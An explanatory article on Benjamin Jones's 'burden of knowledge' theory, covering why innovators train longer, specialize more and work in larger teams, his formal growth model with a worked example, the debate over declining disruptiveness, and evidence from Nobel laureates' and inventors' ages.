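# The burden of knowledge: why scientists train longer before they innovate, and whether that limits research

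## What the burden of knowledge is

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that a person must learn before adding something new to a field. The economist Benjamin F. Jones of Northwestern University developed the idea in the 2000s. Economists and sociologists of science now use it to explain why scientists and inventors train for longer, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams than their predecessors. It is also part of a wider dispute about whether research is getting harder and whether the extra learning might one day halt research.

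Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from two observations. Nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the limit of what people know in a field, so future innovators must first spend years reaching it. The frontier also moves as people learn more. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, Jones (2010) draws on Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants to say that a person must first climb up the giants' backs, and that accumulating knowledge can make the climb harder.

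The argument depends on both observations. If the frontier stood still, each generation could manage with the schooling of the last, and if children were born knowing everything their parents knew, a moving frontier would not lengthen their training. Machines and money do pass between generations in roughly that way. A factory owner can leave her daughter a working machine, but not her knowledge of engineering. The daughter can inherit the books, but she still has to read and understand them, only as fast as a human brain can learn. Economists call the knowledge and skill that a person carries human capital, and Jones's point is that nobody can bequeath it. Every newcomer therefore starts with none of the knowledge a society has accumulated, even after it has grown for centuries.

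Jones gauges the scale roughly by counting journal articles. Researchers published 941,000 of them in 2006, and the annual number had been growing by about 5.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 13 years. If a researcher can absorb only a fixed number of articles, the share of the literature they know shrinks at about the same rate. But many articles repeat, correct or replace older ones, and no newcomer needs to read them all, so the amount a person has to learn probably grows much more slowly than the number of articles.

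The depth of knowledge is how much a person would have to learn to reach the frontier across a whole field, and the breadth of expertise is the share of the field in which one researcher reaches it. If mastering a whole field would take 20 years, a student who trains for five reaches the frontier in a quarter of it. If the depth then doubles to 40 years, the next student must either train for ten years to cover the same quarter or train for five and cover only an eighth. Two people with five years' training each could once have carried out an idea that draws on half the field, but it now takes four.

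### The microprocessor as an example

Jones illustrates the need for several specialists with the invention of the microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel, then a year-old maker of memory chips, to produce a set of chips for its machines. *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* (Aspray, 1997) describes how Ted Hoff, an electrical engineer who ran Intel's applications research, found Busicom's design too complicated. He had been working with the PDP-8, a small computer that did a lot with very few kinds of instruction, and he proposed a general-purpose processor on the same principle, which Busicom could program to behave like a calculator. His design needed four chips instead of Busicom's twelve. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Hoff drew up the target specification with another engineer, Stanley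 Mazor.

But Hoff was, by his own admission, not a chip designer, and Intel's designers knew memory chips rather than logic chips. When the Busicom engineer Masatoshi Shima came to California in April 1970 to check on progress, he found almost none. Intel had just hired Federico Faggin, a physicist who at Fairchild Semiconductor had helped develop a new way to make dense chips. With some help from Shima and Mazor, Faggin settled the remaining questions about the architecture, designed the circuits and laid out the chips in under a year. The processor, the Intel 4004, had 2,300 transistors.

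Jones uses the example to show that one man had an idea he could not have built. But part of the delay came from Intel's priorities, because its managers had moved Hoff to another contract and put memory chips first. Other companies were working towards similar designs, and Laws (2018), in *Who Invented the Microprocessor?*, reports that most historians think the microprocessor was simply an idea whose time had come. Shima's case also complicates the example. He had a degree in organic chemistry and learned electronics from textbooks and a one-month course, yet within about two years of joining Busicom he had designed a calculator that sold well. The field was young enough that an outsider could still reach part of the frontier quickly.

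### Three ways to respond, and what they cost

As a field accumulates knowledge, would-be innovators can train for longer, learn a smaller part of the field, or work with people who know the other parts. Most do some of each, and specializing usually leads to teamwork because specialists need one another's knowledge.

Longer training delays the rewards of a research career. Jones estimates that each year of delay reduces the career's value by about 10 percent for someone deciding whether to enter it. He takes this figure from how much an extra year of schooling raises wages in general, and grants that scientists may enjoy learning more than most people do, in which case it overstates their loss. He also estimates that the age at which innovators became active rose by six to eight years over the twentieth century, which at 10 percent a year removes roughly half the career's value. Some talented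 people will then go into finance or law instead. The lost years may also be unusually productive ones, because young scientists produced a larger share of the great discoveries in the past, when training took up less of their time.

Specialization saves time but leaves a researcher with less knowledge to combine. It also makes other people's ideas harder to judge. The US patent office has traditionally given each application to a single examiner, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has long relied on panels that each cover a narrow area. A proposal that crosses several areas may never reach anyone who can assess all of it.

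Specialization may also make individual scientists less innovative over time. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) examined 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They found that scientists who moved between fields were more likely to stay innovative throughout their careers, while those who kept to narrow fields became less innovative with age. This does not prove that a typical specialist would gain by moving, because people who change fields may differ in other ways, such as confidence or job security.

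Teams combine specialists' knowledge to recover the breadth that individuals lack, and they are still growing. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, a study from September 2026, estimates that average team size rose 37 percent between 2010 and 2022 in its sample of about 38,000 papers. Teamwork has drawbacks, partly because rewards such as Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals go to individuals. Jones expects such rewards to make researchers hoard ideas, choose partners based on who will get the credit, and quarrel over it afterwards.

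### Two rival explanations

Fishing out is the idea that discoveries get harder because people make the easiest ones first. If that is right, a fully trained researcher at the frontier will still find less in a year than a predecessor did. Under the burden of knowledge, the remaining discoveries may be no harder than the old ones, but people need more training before they can attempt them. Both accounts predict that output per researcher will fall, so a fall in output doesn't show which is right. Jones instead looks at when inventors start, how narrowly they specialize and how large their teams are. Fishing out gives no obvious reason for inventors to start later or specialize more, though it might explain bigger teams, since a harder problem could need more people. Jones does not reject fishing out, and his model allows for both.

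Other people blame scientific institutions for the slowdown, citing grant panels that avoid risk, peer review that rejects unorthodox work, and time lost to paperwork. The sociologist Erin Leahey says in Advanced Science News' *With fewer disruptive studies, is science becoming an echo chamber?* that administrative duties probably keep academics from reading widely. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, says in Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) that learning how to improve these institutions could greatly improve human welfare. If institutions are the cause, research could speed up again even if scientists still had as much to learn.

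Institutional failure and the burden of knowledge are hard to distinguish in practice. Between 1970 and 2007, the average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant rose from 35 to 42, and a common explanation was that older reviewers favored their own generation. Jones replies that training had lengthened and the scientific workforce had aged, and that nobody has explained why such a bias would keep growing. But he also thinks that rules designed for lone researchers hold back science that depends on teams. Some of what looks like institutional failure may therefore be a delayed effect of the burden.

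### Two measures of how research is going

Research productivity is technological progress, usually measured as a growth rate, divided by the number of researchers producing it. Suppose 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and a generation later the same 2 percent takes 400 researchers. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level, although yields are still growing at the same rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, the growth theorist Charles I. Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and colleagues (2020) find that sustaining Moore's Law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This measure depends on counting progress in percentages, since a doubling now adds far more transistors than it did then.

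The disruption index, or CD index, is calculated from the later papers that cite a given paper or any of the works in its reference list. These later papers fall into three groups, which *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) sets out for patents: some cite only the original, some cite only its predecessors, and some cite both. The index is the number that cite only the original minus the number that cite both, divided by the total in all three groups. If six of ten later papers cite only the original, two cite both and two cite only the predecessors, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

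Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later authors no longer needed the work that came before the paper. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) gives a score of 0.62 to Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. It gives −0.22 to Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used existing theorems to build a method for calculating the structure of electrons. Both contributions won Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not necessarily mean the work was poor.

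Across 25 million papers, Park and colleagues found that the average score fell in every broad area between 1945 and 2010, in the physical sciences from 0.36 to zero. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, while less disruptive ones multiplied. Park and colleagues see the similar decline across fields as evidence against fishing out, because different fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same rate. But a fault in the index could also produce a similar fall everywhere, and critics have proposed two. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, note that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, and they trace the decline to such records. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) attributes the decline to lengthening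 reference lists, which make a later paper more likely to cite both a work and one of its predecessors.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply to Holst's group in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline still appears in the group's own statistical model. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since listed 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of the five people who compiled the list also wrote the disputed 2023 paper, so the count is not neutral. But some of the studies use the wording of patents or the similarity of successive car models instead of citations, so criticisms about reference lists don't apply to them. Some decline looks real, but its size and cause are uncertain. The burden of knowledge is one of about ten possible causes on the list, along with peer review and the dominance of established researchers.

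### Existence, slowdown and halt

People who write about the burden of knowledge often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the burden exists, meaning whether newcomers must learn more than their predecessors did before they can contribute. Inventors now produce their first invention later and have narrower careers, which suggests that it does, unless something else explains these changes better.

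In Benjamin Jones's model, whether the burden slows research depends on whether the time needed to learn new knowledge grows faster than the capability that knowledge gives the learner. Slower research can mean either lower output per researcher or slower overall progress. Output per researcher can fall for decades without slowing overall progress, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. The chip industry, for example, kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a steady pace while its research productivity fell sharply, because it hired so many more researchers. In the published version of his paper, Jones (2009) offers the burden as a reason why productivity growth did not accelerate during the twentieth century despite an enormous expansion of research.

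Jones's model does not imply the much stronger claim that the burden could stop research altogether. With a growing population, the model gives steady growth, but at a lower rate than without the burden. To argue that research will halt, someone would have to show that the supply of researchers will stop growing, that people cannot go on dividing knowledge into ever smaller specialties, or that training will eventually fill a whole working life. Jones also allows that the burden could shrink, because a scientific revolution might simplify a field so much that the next generation has less to learn.

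## How Jones's model works

Jones built his model to work out how much people would choose to learn, and how fast their economy would grow, if new ideas kept adding to what newcomers had to master. In the model, people weigh the cost of education against the income it brings. This leads to two results that don't follow simply from there being more to learn. People choose more education over time even if knowledge gets no deeper, and they choose the same amount in deep fields as in shallow ones.

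### Production or research

Everyone in the model chooses a career once, at birth. They become either production workers, who need no education, or researchers, who pay for an education and then earn their income from their ideas. Jones leaves out machines and buildings, so output depends only on the number of production workers and their productivity, X, which is the amount each worker produces using all the ideas discovered so far.

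Each idea raises productivity. The inventor holds a patent for z years and charges firms a fee equal to all the extra output the idea makes possible. Once the patent expires, firms can use the idea for free, and the gain goes to workers as higher wages. A production worker's wage therefore equals productivity z years earlier.

People choose the career with the higher expected lifetime income. If research paid better than production, more people would enter it, and crowding would lower researchers' incomes until the advantage disappeared. A researcher's lifetime income, after paying for education, therefore equals a production worker's. Wages grow at the same rate as productivity, which Jones calls g, so researchers' incomes must too. Most of the model's results follow from this link between researchers' incomes and productivity.

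### The circle of knowledge

Jones arranges all knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry and another economics. A future researcher picks a starting point and learns everything up to the frontier along an arc to its right. The length of the arc is the researcher's breadth of expertise, b, so someone with a b of 0.25 has mastered a quarter of the circle. The depth of knowledge, D, is the same at every point, so the total amount a person learns is b times D.

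The cost of learning it is

E = (bD)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost rises as a person learns more. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much, and if ε is 2, it costs four times as much. Jones requires only that ε be greater than zero. E is a cost in money or effort, which the researcher pays all at once. It is not a number of years, and in the basic version of the model researchers start work immediately.

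Depth depends on productivity:

D = X^δ

The elasticity δ (delta) is the percentage by which knowledge deepens when productivity rises 1 percent. If δ is 1.5, doubling productivity makes knowledge about 2.8 times as deep. If δ is zero, new ideas replace old ones and newcomers have no more to learn than before. Jones also allows δ to be negative, meaning that new ideas simplify a field, as in the scientific revolutions that the historian Thomas Kuhn described.

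### What a researcher produces

Once educated, researchers have ideas at random moments. Multiplying the average number of ideas a year by the average amount each adds to productivity gives a researcher's expected output:

X^χ · L^(−σ) · b^β

The term X^χ represents the effect of existing knowledge on new work. If χ (chi) is negative, fishing out dominates, so each advance makes the next one harder. If χ is positive, existing tools and theories help new work more than fishing out hurts it.

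L is the number of researchers who share a specialty, and σ (sigma) measures how much they duplicate one another's work. If σ is 0.2, doubling L lowers each researcher's output by 13 percent.

The last term, b^β, is the value of breadth. With a β (beta) of 0.5, a researcher who knows half as much of the circle produces 29 percent less. Jones expects β to be positive mainly because broader researchers have more facts, theories and methods to combine. He adds that they may be better at judging which of their ideas will work.

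A researcher's income is this output multiplied by the size of the market, meaning the number of production workers who will use the idea while the patent lasts. A larger population therefore makes every idea more valuable.

Carrying out an idea requires expertise across some share of the circle, k, which varies at random from idea to idea. In his June 2004 draft, Jones gives the examples of a statistician who can develop a new statistical method alone and an engineer who has an idea for a space shuttle but needs other specialists to build it. The researcher recruits as few people as possible, so if each person has mastered a share b of the circle, the team has k/b members, rounded up. An idea that needs 0.6 of the circle takes three people if each has mastered a quarter of the circle.

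If k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, researchers who each know a quarter of the circle will work in teams of one, two, three and four equally often, for an average of 2.5. If their breadth halves to an eighth, the average rises to 4.5. Narrower expertise therefore leads directly to larger teams, provided that the breadth of researchers' ideas, which Jones calls their "reach", does not shrink as quickly as the breadth of their knowledge, which he calls their "grasp". Researchers who only had ideas within their own specialties would never need partners.

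Larger teams can also increase the number of patents that carry a researcher's name, even when researchers have no more ideas than before. Suppose each person has an idea of their own every five years. With an average team of 2.5 people, each researcher takes part in one project every two years, and with an average of 4.5, in almost one a year. The number of inventions per researcher is the same in both cases.

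### How much education people buy

Crowding lowers output, so each newcomer looks for the emptiest part of the circle, and researchers end up evenly spread around it. Their only remaining choice is how broad to make their expertise.

Let R be the income a researcher expects from a lifetime of ideas, before subtracting the cost of education. R is proportional to b^β, so an extra 1 percent of breadth raises it by β percent. The same extra breadth raises the cost of education by ε percent. A researcher will keep broadening until the extra income just covers the extra cost, which happens when βR = εE. Education therefore takes a fixed share of research income:

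E/R = β/ε

If β is 0.5 and ε is 2, education's share of R is a quarter. Researchers keep R − E, so education costs β/(ε − β) of what they keep, or a third in this example. The 2004 draft gives this second ratio correctly, but the appendix to the 2005 working paper prints it upside down. The result holds only if ε is greater than β. Otherwise, a researcher who gained by learning a little more would gain again from the next step, and would continue until they had learned the whole circle.

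Since spending on education is a fixed share of income and incomes grow at g, it grows at g too. This growth does not depend on depth and would occur even if δ were zero. In a richer economy with a larger market, a broad researcher's ideas earn more, so breadth is worth paying more for. Longer education is therefore not in itself evidence of a growing burden of knowledge, although people often cite it as such.

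### When expertise narrows

The cost of education is (bD)^ε, so if the cost grows at g, the amount each person learns, bD, must grow at g/ε. Depth meanwhile grows at δg. Breadth is the amount learned divided by the depth, so its growth rate is the difference between the two:

g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε)g

Expertise narrows only if δ is greater than 1/ε, which means that knowledge deepens faster than the amount people choose to learn grows. With an ε of 2, for example, δ has to exceed 0.5. If δ is only 0.3, newcomers still have more to learn each year, but they choose to get enough extra education that their expertise becomes broader.

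Jones's simpler calculation in *As Science Evolves*, based on counts of journal articles, has no such threshold because he fixes the amount a person can learn. The larger model gives nearly the same result when ε is very large, because learning more is then so hard that people hardly increase how much they learn. The two versions differ most when people can still learn much more than their predecessors with reasonable effort.

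### The growth rate

Total progress in a year is the average researcher's output multiplied by the number of researchers. Dividing total progress by the level of productivity, X, gives productivity's growth rate, g. For g to stay constant, total progress must also grow at rate g. The number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, gL, so output per researcher must grow at g − gL.

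The three terms in a researcher's output determine how fast it actually grows. Existing knowledge contributes χg. Crowding contributes −σgL, since the number of people in each specialty rises with the population. Changing breadth contributes β times the growth rate of breadth, or −β(δ − 1/ε)g. Setting the sum of these equal to g − gL and solving for g gives

g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

The formula applies only when the denominator is positive. A stronger burden (a higher δ) makes the denominator larger and growth slower. The size of the effect depends on β. If breadth made no difference to a researcher's output, β would be zero and the burden would not affect growth, however narrowly researchers specialized.

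Growth is also proportional to population growth, as in Charles I. Jones's work from the 1990s. A growing population supplies more researchers and a larger market for their ideas. If the population is constant, the formula gives no steady growth.

The exception is when χ − β(δ − 1/ε) equals exactly 1. Existing knowledge then helps researchers just enough that a fixed number of them can keep productivity growing at a steady rate, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. But population growth would then make productivity growth accelerate without limit, and that acceleration has not happened. Benjamin Jones points out that a heavier burden of knowledge makes this case harder to reach, because the value of existing knowledge has to rise faster to compensate.

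Patent length and the death rate do not appear in the formula. In the basic model they can affect how rich people are at a given time, but not the long-run growth rate.

### A worked example

Jones does not estimate the parameters, so any numbers are only illustrative. If χ is 0, β is 0.5, ε is 2, σ is 0.2 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, the numerator of the formula is 0.8 percent. The table shows the results for three strengths of the burden, and for a fourth case with fishing out instead.

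| Case | Productivity growth | Change in breadth | Change in output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (knowledge gets no deeper) | 1.07% a year | +0.53% a year | +0.07% a year |
| δ = 0.5 (breadth stays constant) | 0.80% a year | 0 | −0.20% a year |
| δ = 1.5 (expertise narrows) | 0.53% a year | −0.53% a year | −0.47% a year |
| δ = 0.5 and χ = −0.5 (fishing out) | 0.53% a year | 0 | −0.47% a year |

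When δ is 1.5, breadth halves in about 130 years. Productivity doubles over the same period, which makes knowledge 2.8 times as deep. Each researcher covers half as much of the circle at 2.8 times the depth, and so learns about 1.4 times as much. With an ε of 2, their education costs twice as much, in line with incomes, which have also doubled.

The burden already lowers growth when δ is 0.5, even though nobody becomes more specialized. Without the burden, researchers would have spent their rising incomes on becoming broader and more productive, and growth would have been 1.07 percent instead of 0.80. Someone who looked only for narrowing expertise would miss this loss. (The case with no burden could not last forever, since nobody can learn more than the whole circle.)

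The last two rows have the same growth rate and the same fall in output per researcher, but expertise narrows and teams grow only in the row with the stronger burden.

Output per researcher in the table is the absolute amount each person adds to productivity. Research productivity, which is the percentage growth in productivity per researcher, falls by 1 percent a year in all four cases because growth is steady while the number of researchers rises with the population. On a steady growth path, the rate of this decline therefore does not indicate how strong the burden is.

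### Why education should not differ between fields

To compare fields, Jones replaces the single circle with several, each with its own depth. Fields also differ in opportunity, so some are "hot" and others "cold". In the model, people choose the same amount of education however deep their field is.

In Jones's model, people are free to choose their field. If one field offered a higher lifetime income than another, newcomers would enter it until the advantage was gone. Lifetime incomes are therefore equal across fields, and since education is a fixed share of income, spending on education is equal too. People who enter a field twice as deep as another pay for the same total amount of knowledge, but they cover half the breadth and work in larger teams.

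In the worked example, halving a researcher's breadth lowers output by 29 percent. If the two fields offered equal opportunities, fewer people would enter the deeper one, until reduced crowding made up the difference. The deeper field would have only about 18 percent as many researchers as the shallower one with a σ of 0.2, and half as many with a σ of 0.5. It could have as many researchers as the shallower one if its opportunities were about 41 percent better.

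Real students do not move between fields this freely, because they have different talents and tastes and some professions limit entry. If these barriers mattered much, education could differ between fields even if Jones were right about the burden of knowledge. But inventors in very different fields obtain their first patent at about the same age.

### Six predictions

Jones derives six predictions, three about change over time and three about differences between fields:

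1. Later generations of researchers get more education.
2. They specialize more narrowly, provided δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. They work in larger teams, under the same condition.
4. Researchers specialize more narrowly in deeper fields.
5. They also work in larger teams there.
6. Researchers in different fields get the same amount of education.

Rising education alone is weak evidence of a growing burden of knowledge, because education would rise anyway. But rising education combined with narrowing expertise is hard to explain without a growing burden. If people learn a smaller part of their field and the field is no deeper than before, their education should take less time. If it takes more time, either the field has become deeper or the same knowledge takes longer to learn, perhaps because teaching has become less efficient. The model rules out the second possibility by assuming that the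 time needed to learn a given amount of knowledge doesn't change.

The 2005 version of Jones's paper derives six predictions from the model and then tests them on patent data. The abstract of the published 2009 version instead starts with six facts about inventors and then offers a model to show how they "can emerge in tandem". This claim is more modest and probably fairer. A model that accounts for six known facts with a few assumptions is useful, but there would be more reason to trust it if it predicted something that nobody had yet measured.

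The 2005 abstract mentioned only narrower expertise as a way for innovators to respond to the burden, and the 2009 abstract adds longer education. The 2009 abstract also reports "little variation" between fields in the age at first invention, whereas in the model that age is exactly the same in every field.

### When education takes time

The basic model leaves out the most familiar cost of a long education, which is that students are not yet doing research. In an appendix to the 2005 paper, Jones adds it by making the length of education

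T = α ln(bD)

where T is in years, ln is the natural logarithm and α (alpha) sets how much time learning takes. With a logarithm, each doubling of the amount learned adds the same number of years. If α is 10, each doubling adds about seven.

The six predictions still hold. Education still takes a constant share of income on a steady growth path, so the amount people learn keeps rising and their training gets longer. Training still lasts equally long in every field. But people spend less on education than in the basic model, because more education now delays their income. Suppose α is 10 and people face a 2 percent risk of death each year, which gives them a life expectancy of 50 years. With the other values from the worked example, the share of research income spent on education falls from 25 to 19 percent.

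These numbers probably understate the loss from delay. In Jones's model, the risk of death also serves as the interest rate, and 2 percent is low for that purpose. At that rate, starting research a year later lowers the value of a researcher's career by only 1.2 percent, whereas Jones estimates the loss at about 10 percent in his later policy work.

Longer training also slows growth, because a smaller share of each generation's researchers is at work at any time. Jones gives a simple formula only for the case where breadth stays constant, so that δ equals 1/ε:

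g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + (α/ε)(φ + gL))

where φ (phi) is the yearly risk of death. With the same numbers as before, growth falls from 0.80 to 0.70 percent a year, and training lengthens by about a third of a year per decade. In this version the burden slows growth even though nobody's expertise narrows. When breadth changes as well, both effects operate together, and Jones leaves the growth rate as an equation without a simple solution.

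### The strongest assumptions

Jones assumes that researchers find the partners they need and carry out their ideas immediately, and that they keep all the profit while their partners help without pay. He acknowledges in the 2004 draft that this is a very simple treatment of teamwork. In reality, specialists have to find one another, explain their work and agree on how to share the rewards. If this becomes harder as teams grow, specialization will slow research by more than the formula implies.

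But the model also leaves out one of the main benefits of teamwork, which is that two specialists can come up with an idea in conversation that neither would have thought of alone. In the model, each idea comes to one person, and only that person's breadth affects how productive they are. If real teams often come up with ideas together, they recover some of the breadth that their members lack, and narrower expertise does less damage than the model implies.

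In the model with a single circle, knowledge is equally deep everywhere. The version with several circles lets depth differ between fields, but each idea must then stay within its own field, so nobody can combine biology with computing. Researchers also cannot open up a new field, because knowledge gets deeper while the circle stays the same size. In real life, a newcomer can sometimes avoid long training by entering a field that has only just begun, as Masatoshi Shima did in electronics.

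The elasticities never change either. Education takes a constant share of income because Jones writes both its cost and its benefit as simple powers of breadth. If people neared the limit of what they could learn, each additional piece of knowledge would be much harder to learn than the last, and ε would in effect rise. In the worked example with δ at 1.5, an extremely high ε would reduce growth from 0.53 to about 0.46 percent a year, and breadth would fall almost as fast as depth increased.

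Researchers in the model also study only once. In Jones's 2004 draft, their output depended on the state of knowledge when they were born, so they never benefited from later discoveries. In the 2005 draft, it depends on current knowledge, so they benefit from new discoveries without further study. The growth formula is the same in both. Neither draft includes the time that working scientists spend keeping up with their field, which would presumably also increase as knowledge accumulates.

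Finally, the risk of death in the model is the same at every age, so there is no maximum lifespan. Training can lengthen by the same amount every decade indefinitely, and some researchers will always live long enough to finish it. Human lifespans are limited, however, and if training lengthened by a third of a year per decade, or more than three years a century, it would eventually fill an ordinary working life.

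## How much later scientists and inventors now start

Jones's model predicts that each generation will train for longer than the last. No record shows when a scientist reaches the knowledge frontier, so economists test this prediction using events that happen near that point. They use the age at which people finish a doctorate to measure formal schooling, the age at first patent to measure first output, and the age at first major grant to measure independence. The age at which people do their best work is a less direct guide to training, because it also depends on how long they stay productive afterwards.

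Each of these ages rose at some point in the twentieth century, but in American doctoral education the rise ended in the 1990s and partly reversed.

### Great achievements

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) assembled two lists of outstanding innovators. One has the 547 people who won Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2003. The other has 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology, including Leo Baekeland, who invented the plastic Bakelite, and Steve Wozniak, who built an early personal computer. Jones recorded each person's age when they made the achievement, not when they won the prize. He dated the laureates' work from biographies and used the middle year when it spanned several.

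Only 7 percent of the innovators appear on both lists, but the ages at achievement are nearly the same on each, averaging about 39. People in their 30s produced 42 percent of the achievements, people in their 40s produced 30 percent, and people over 50 produced 14 percent. Albert Einstein and Paul Dirac both made major contributions to physics at 26, but only 7 percent of the innovators had produced their achievements by that age, and none had before 19.

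The average age at which they did their great work rose by 5.8 years per century among the laureates and by 4.9 among the inventors. When Jones adjusted for each person's field and country of birth, both increases were about eight years. The unadjusted increases were smaller because great work had shifted over the century toward fields and countries in which people tend to succeed younger.

The year of the achievement explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the laureates' ages, so these averages are a poor guide to any one person. The inventors' trend is imprecise. Without the adjustments, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to more than nine years per century.

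The almanacs, which simply list each year's notable inventions, show almost the same trend as the Nobel data. The main cause is therefore unlikely to be that Nobel committees came to favor long careers, which would make laureates look older even if discoveries came no later.

### An older population or a later start

The average age of great innovators could have risen simply because the population grew older. Suppose that 30-year-old and 50-year-old researchers are equally likely to make a great discovery. If a country has three 30-year-olds for every 50-year-old, the average age of its discoverers will be 35. If the country ages until the two groups are the same size, the average will rise to 40, even though neither group's chances have changed. If the ratio instead stays at three to one but longer training halves the 30-year-olds' chances, the average will rise from 35 to 38.

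To separate the two effects, Jones writes the probability that a great achievement in year t comes from someone of age a as

P(a, t) = p(a, t) · x(a, t) / Σ [p · x]

where p is the share of the population that is a years old. The other term, x, is innovation potential, the relative chance that a person of that age produces a major advance. The sum runs over all ages, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jones takes p from US census records and then works out what x must have been to produce the ages he observed. Comparable records are hard to find for many other countries, so his main estimates use only the 294 innovators who were born in the United States.

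He builds innovation potential by multiplying two S-shaped curves. The first rises from zero to one as the members of a generation finish training and start work:

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

where μ (mu) is the average age at which active careers begin and ω (omega) sets how much starting ages vary. The second curve falls with age, as people retire, put in less effort or find creative work harder. Jones lets each curve move earlier or later over the century, and chooses the values that make the ages on his lists most probable.

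Great innovators began their active careers at an average age of about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. The estimates imply that about 75 percent of future great innovators were already active at 26 in 1900, compared with only 8 percent in 2000. The age of peak potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40.

Jones found no rise in innovators' productivity after middle age to make up for the lost early years, although better health or a greater value of experience could have produced one. He estimates that a person's lifetime innovation potential fell by about 30 percent as a result.

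There is stronger evidence that innovators start later than that they gain nothing later in their careers. In further estimates, Jones also let the spread of each curve change over time, which reduced the estimated delay at the start of careers to about six years. Estimates of the shift in the later decline ranged from one year earlier to nearly three years later, with wide margins of error, so a modest gain among older innovators remains possible.

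The result barely changes whether p describes the whole population, all workers, or only scientists and engineers. Scientists and engineers are the best match in principle, but the 1900 census sample contains only 56 of them. Jones's choice of innovators matters more. When he includes 738 innovators from all countries, the estimated age at which careers began rises from about 26 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, an increase of just over five years. But this estimate applies American population figures to innovators from all countries, so it is not clearly better.

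Jones then changes one factor at a time. Later career starts would have raised the average age at great achievement by about five years over the century if the population had kept its 1950 age structure. The aging population would have raised it by about three years if innovation potential had stayed as it was in 1950. Together, these effects account for the eight-year rise among American innovators, with about 60 percent due to later starts and 40 percent to an older population.

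An eight-year delay in starting adds only about five years to the average age of achievement because it removes achievements at young ages but leaves most of those from people's 40s and later. Most of the population effect came in the first two-thirds of the century, and in the 1970s and 1980s the baby boomers made the working population younger again.

Longer schooling can explain part of the late start. Jones found data on when 93 percent of the laureates earned their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate. The age at which they earned it rose by about four years per century. Among future laureates in economics, 32 percent of those who finished before 1950 were under 25 at the time, compared with 7 percent of those who finished later, though the whole group contains only 53 people.

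Four years is half of the estimated eight-year delay. The difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error around the eight-year estimate includes four. Much training may also take place after the doctorate, on the job or in temporary research posts (postdocs). Jones then tests whether training determines when people achieve, using careers that the world wars interrupted and a period when physicists became younger.

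### First patents

Nobel laureates are exceptional, so a delay among them might not apply to ordinary researchers. In his 2005 paper, Jones therefore looked at people who held US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents name inventors but do not give their ages, so he looked up their birth dates on AnyBirthday.com, a website with public records on 135 million Americans, searchable by name and zip code. Jones had zip codes for 224,152 inventors, and an automated search found a single match for 56,281 of them.

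Because the patent records begin in 1975, a 50-year-old who first appears in them in 1977 may have patented something years earlier. To avoid counting such people as beginners, Jones used only inventors who first appeared after 1985 and were then between 25 and 35. Someone aged 35 in 1986 was about 24 in 1975, so the records cover nearly all of that person's adult life.

The average age at first patent in this group rose by 0.66 years per decade. At that pace it would rise six to seven years in a century, close to the trend among great innovators. The average age rose in all six broad areas of technology and in 29 of 36 narrower categories. Jones found a similar trend for ages 23 to 33, but none for age ranges that began at 35. The delay therefore seems to affect people who start inventing at the usual time, but not those who start late.

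The patent data cover only about 14 years, during which the average age rose by less than one year, so expressing the trend as a rate per century extrapolates far beyond the data. Some of the rise may also come from the baby boom. American births increased until the late 1950s and then mostly fell until the mid-1970s, so people aged 25 to 35 were slightly older on average in 1999 than in 1985. Jones adjusts the patent trend for technology, team size and ownership, but he does not describe adjusting it for the age of the population, as he did for great innovators.

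The narrow age range also weakens the comparison between fields, because an average of ages between 25 and 35 can hardly be far from 30 in any field. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 30 of the 36 categories, which fits the model's prediction that people in deep and shallow fields train equally long. Jones reports that the similarity holds for other age ranges too, but this strengthens the evidence only if those ranges are much wider.

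Jones's sample covers only 7.5 percent of American inventors, and they worked in smaller teams than average. Patents gave an inventor's zip code only when the inventor had not yet signed over the rights. Most employed inventors sign theirs over to a company in advance, so the sample consists of people who had worked independently at least once. Each state's rules about releasing driver records probably also affected which birth dates the website had.

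Jones checked for bias in several ways. The people in his sample had signed over their other patents to companies about as often as American inventors in general, and the age trend remained when he adjusted for ownership and team size. These results make a serious bias less likely but do not rule one out, because he had no ages for the other 92.5 percent.

A much larger dataset suggests the opposite for more recent years. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, looked up inventors' names and locations in online directories to find the ages of 1.5 million people with US patents granted between 1976 and 2018. Among inventors with more than one patent, those who obtained their first in the most recent decade were younger than those who had done so in the decade before.

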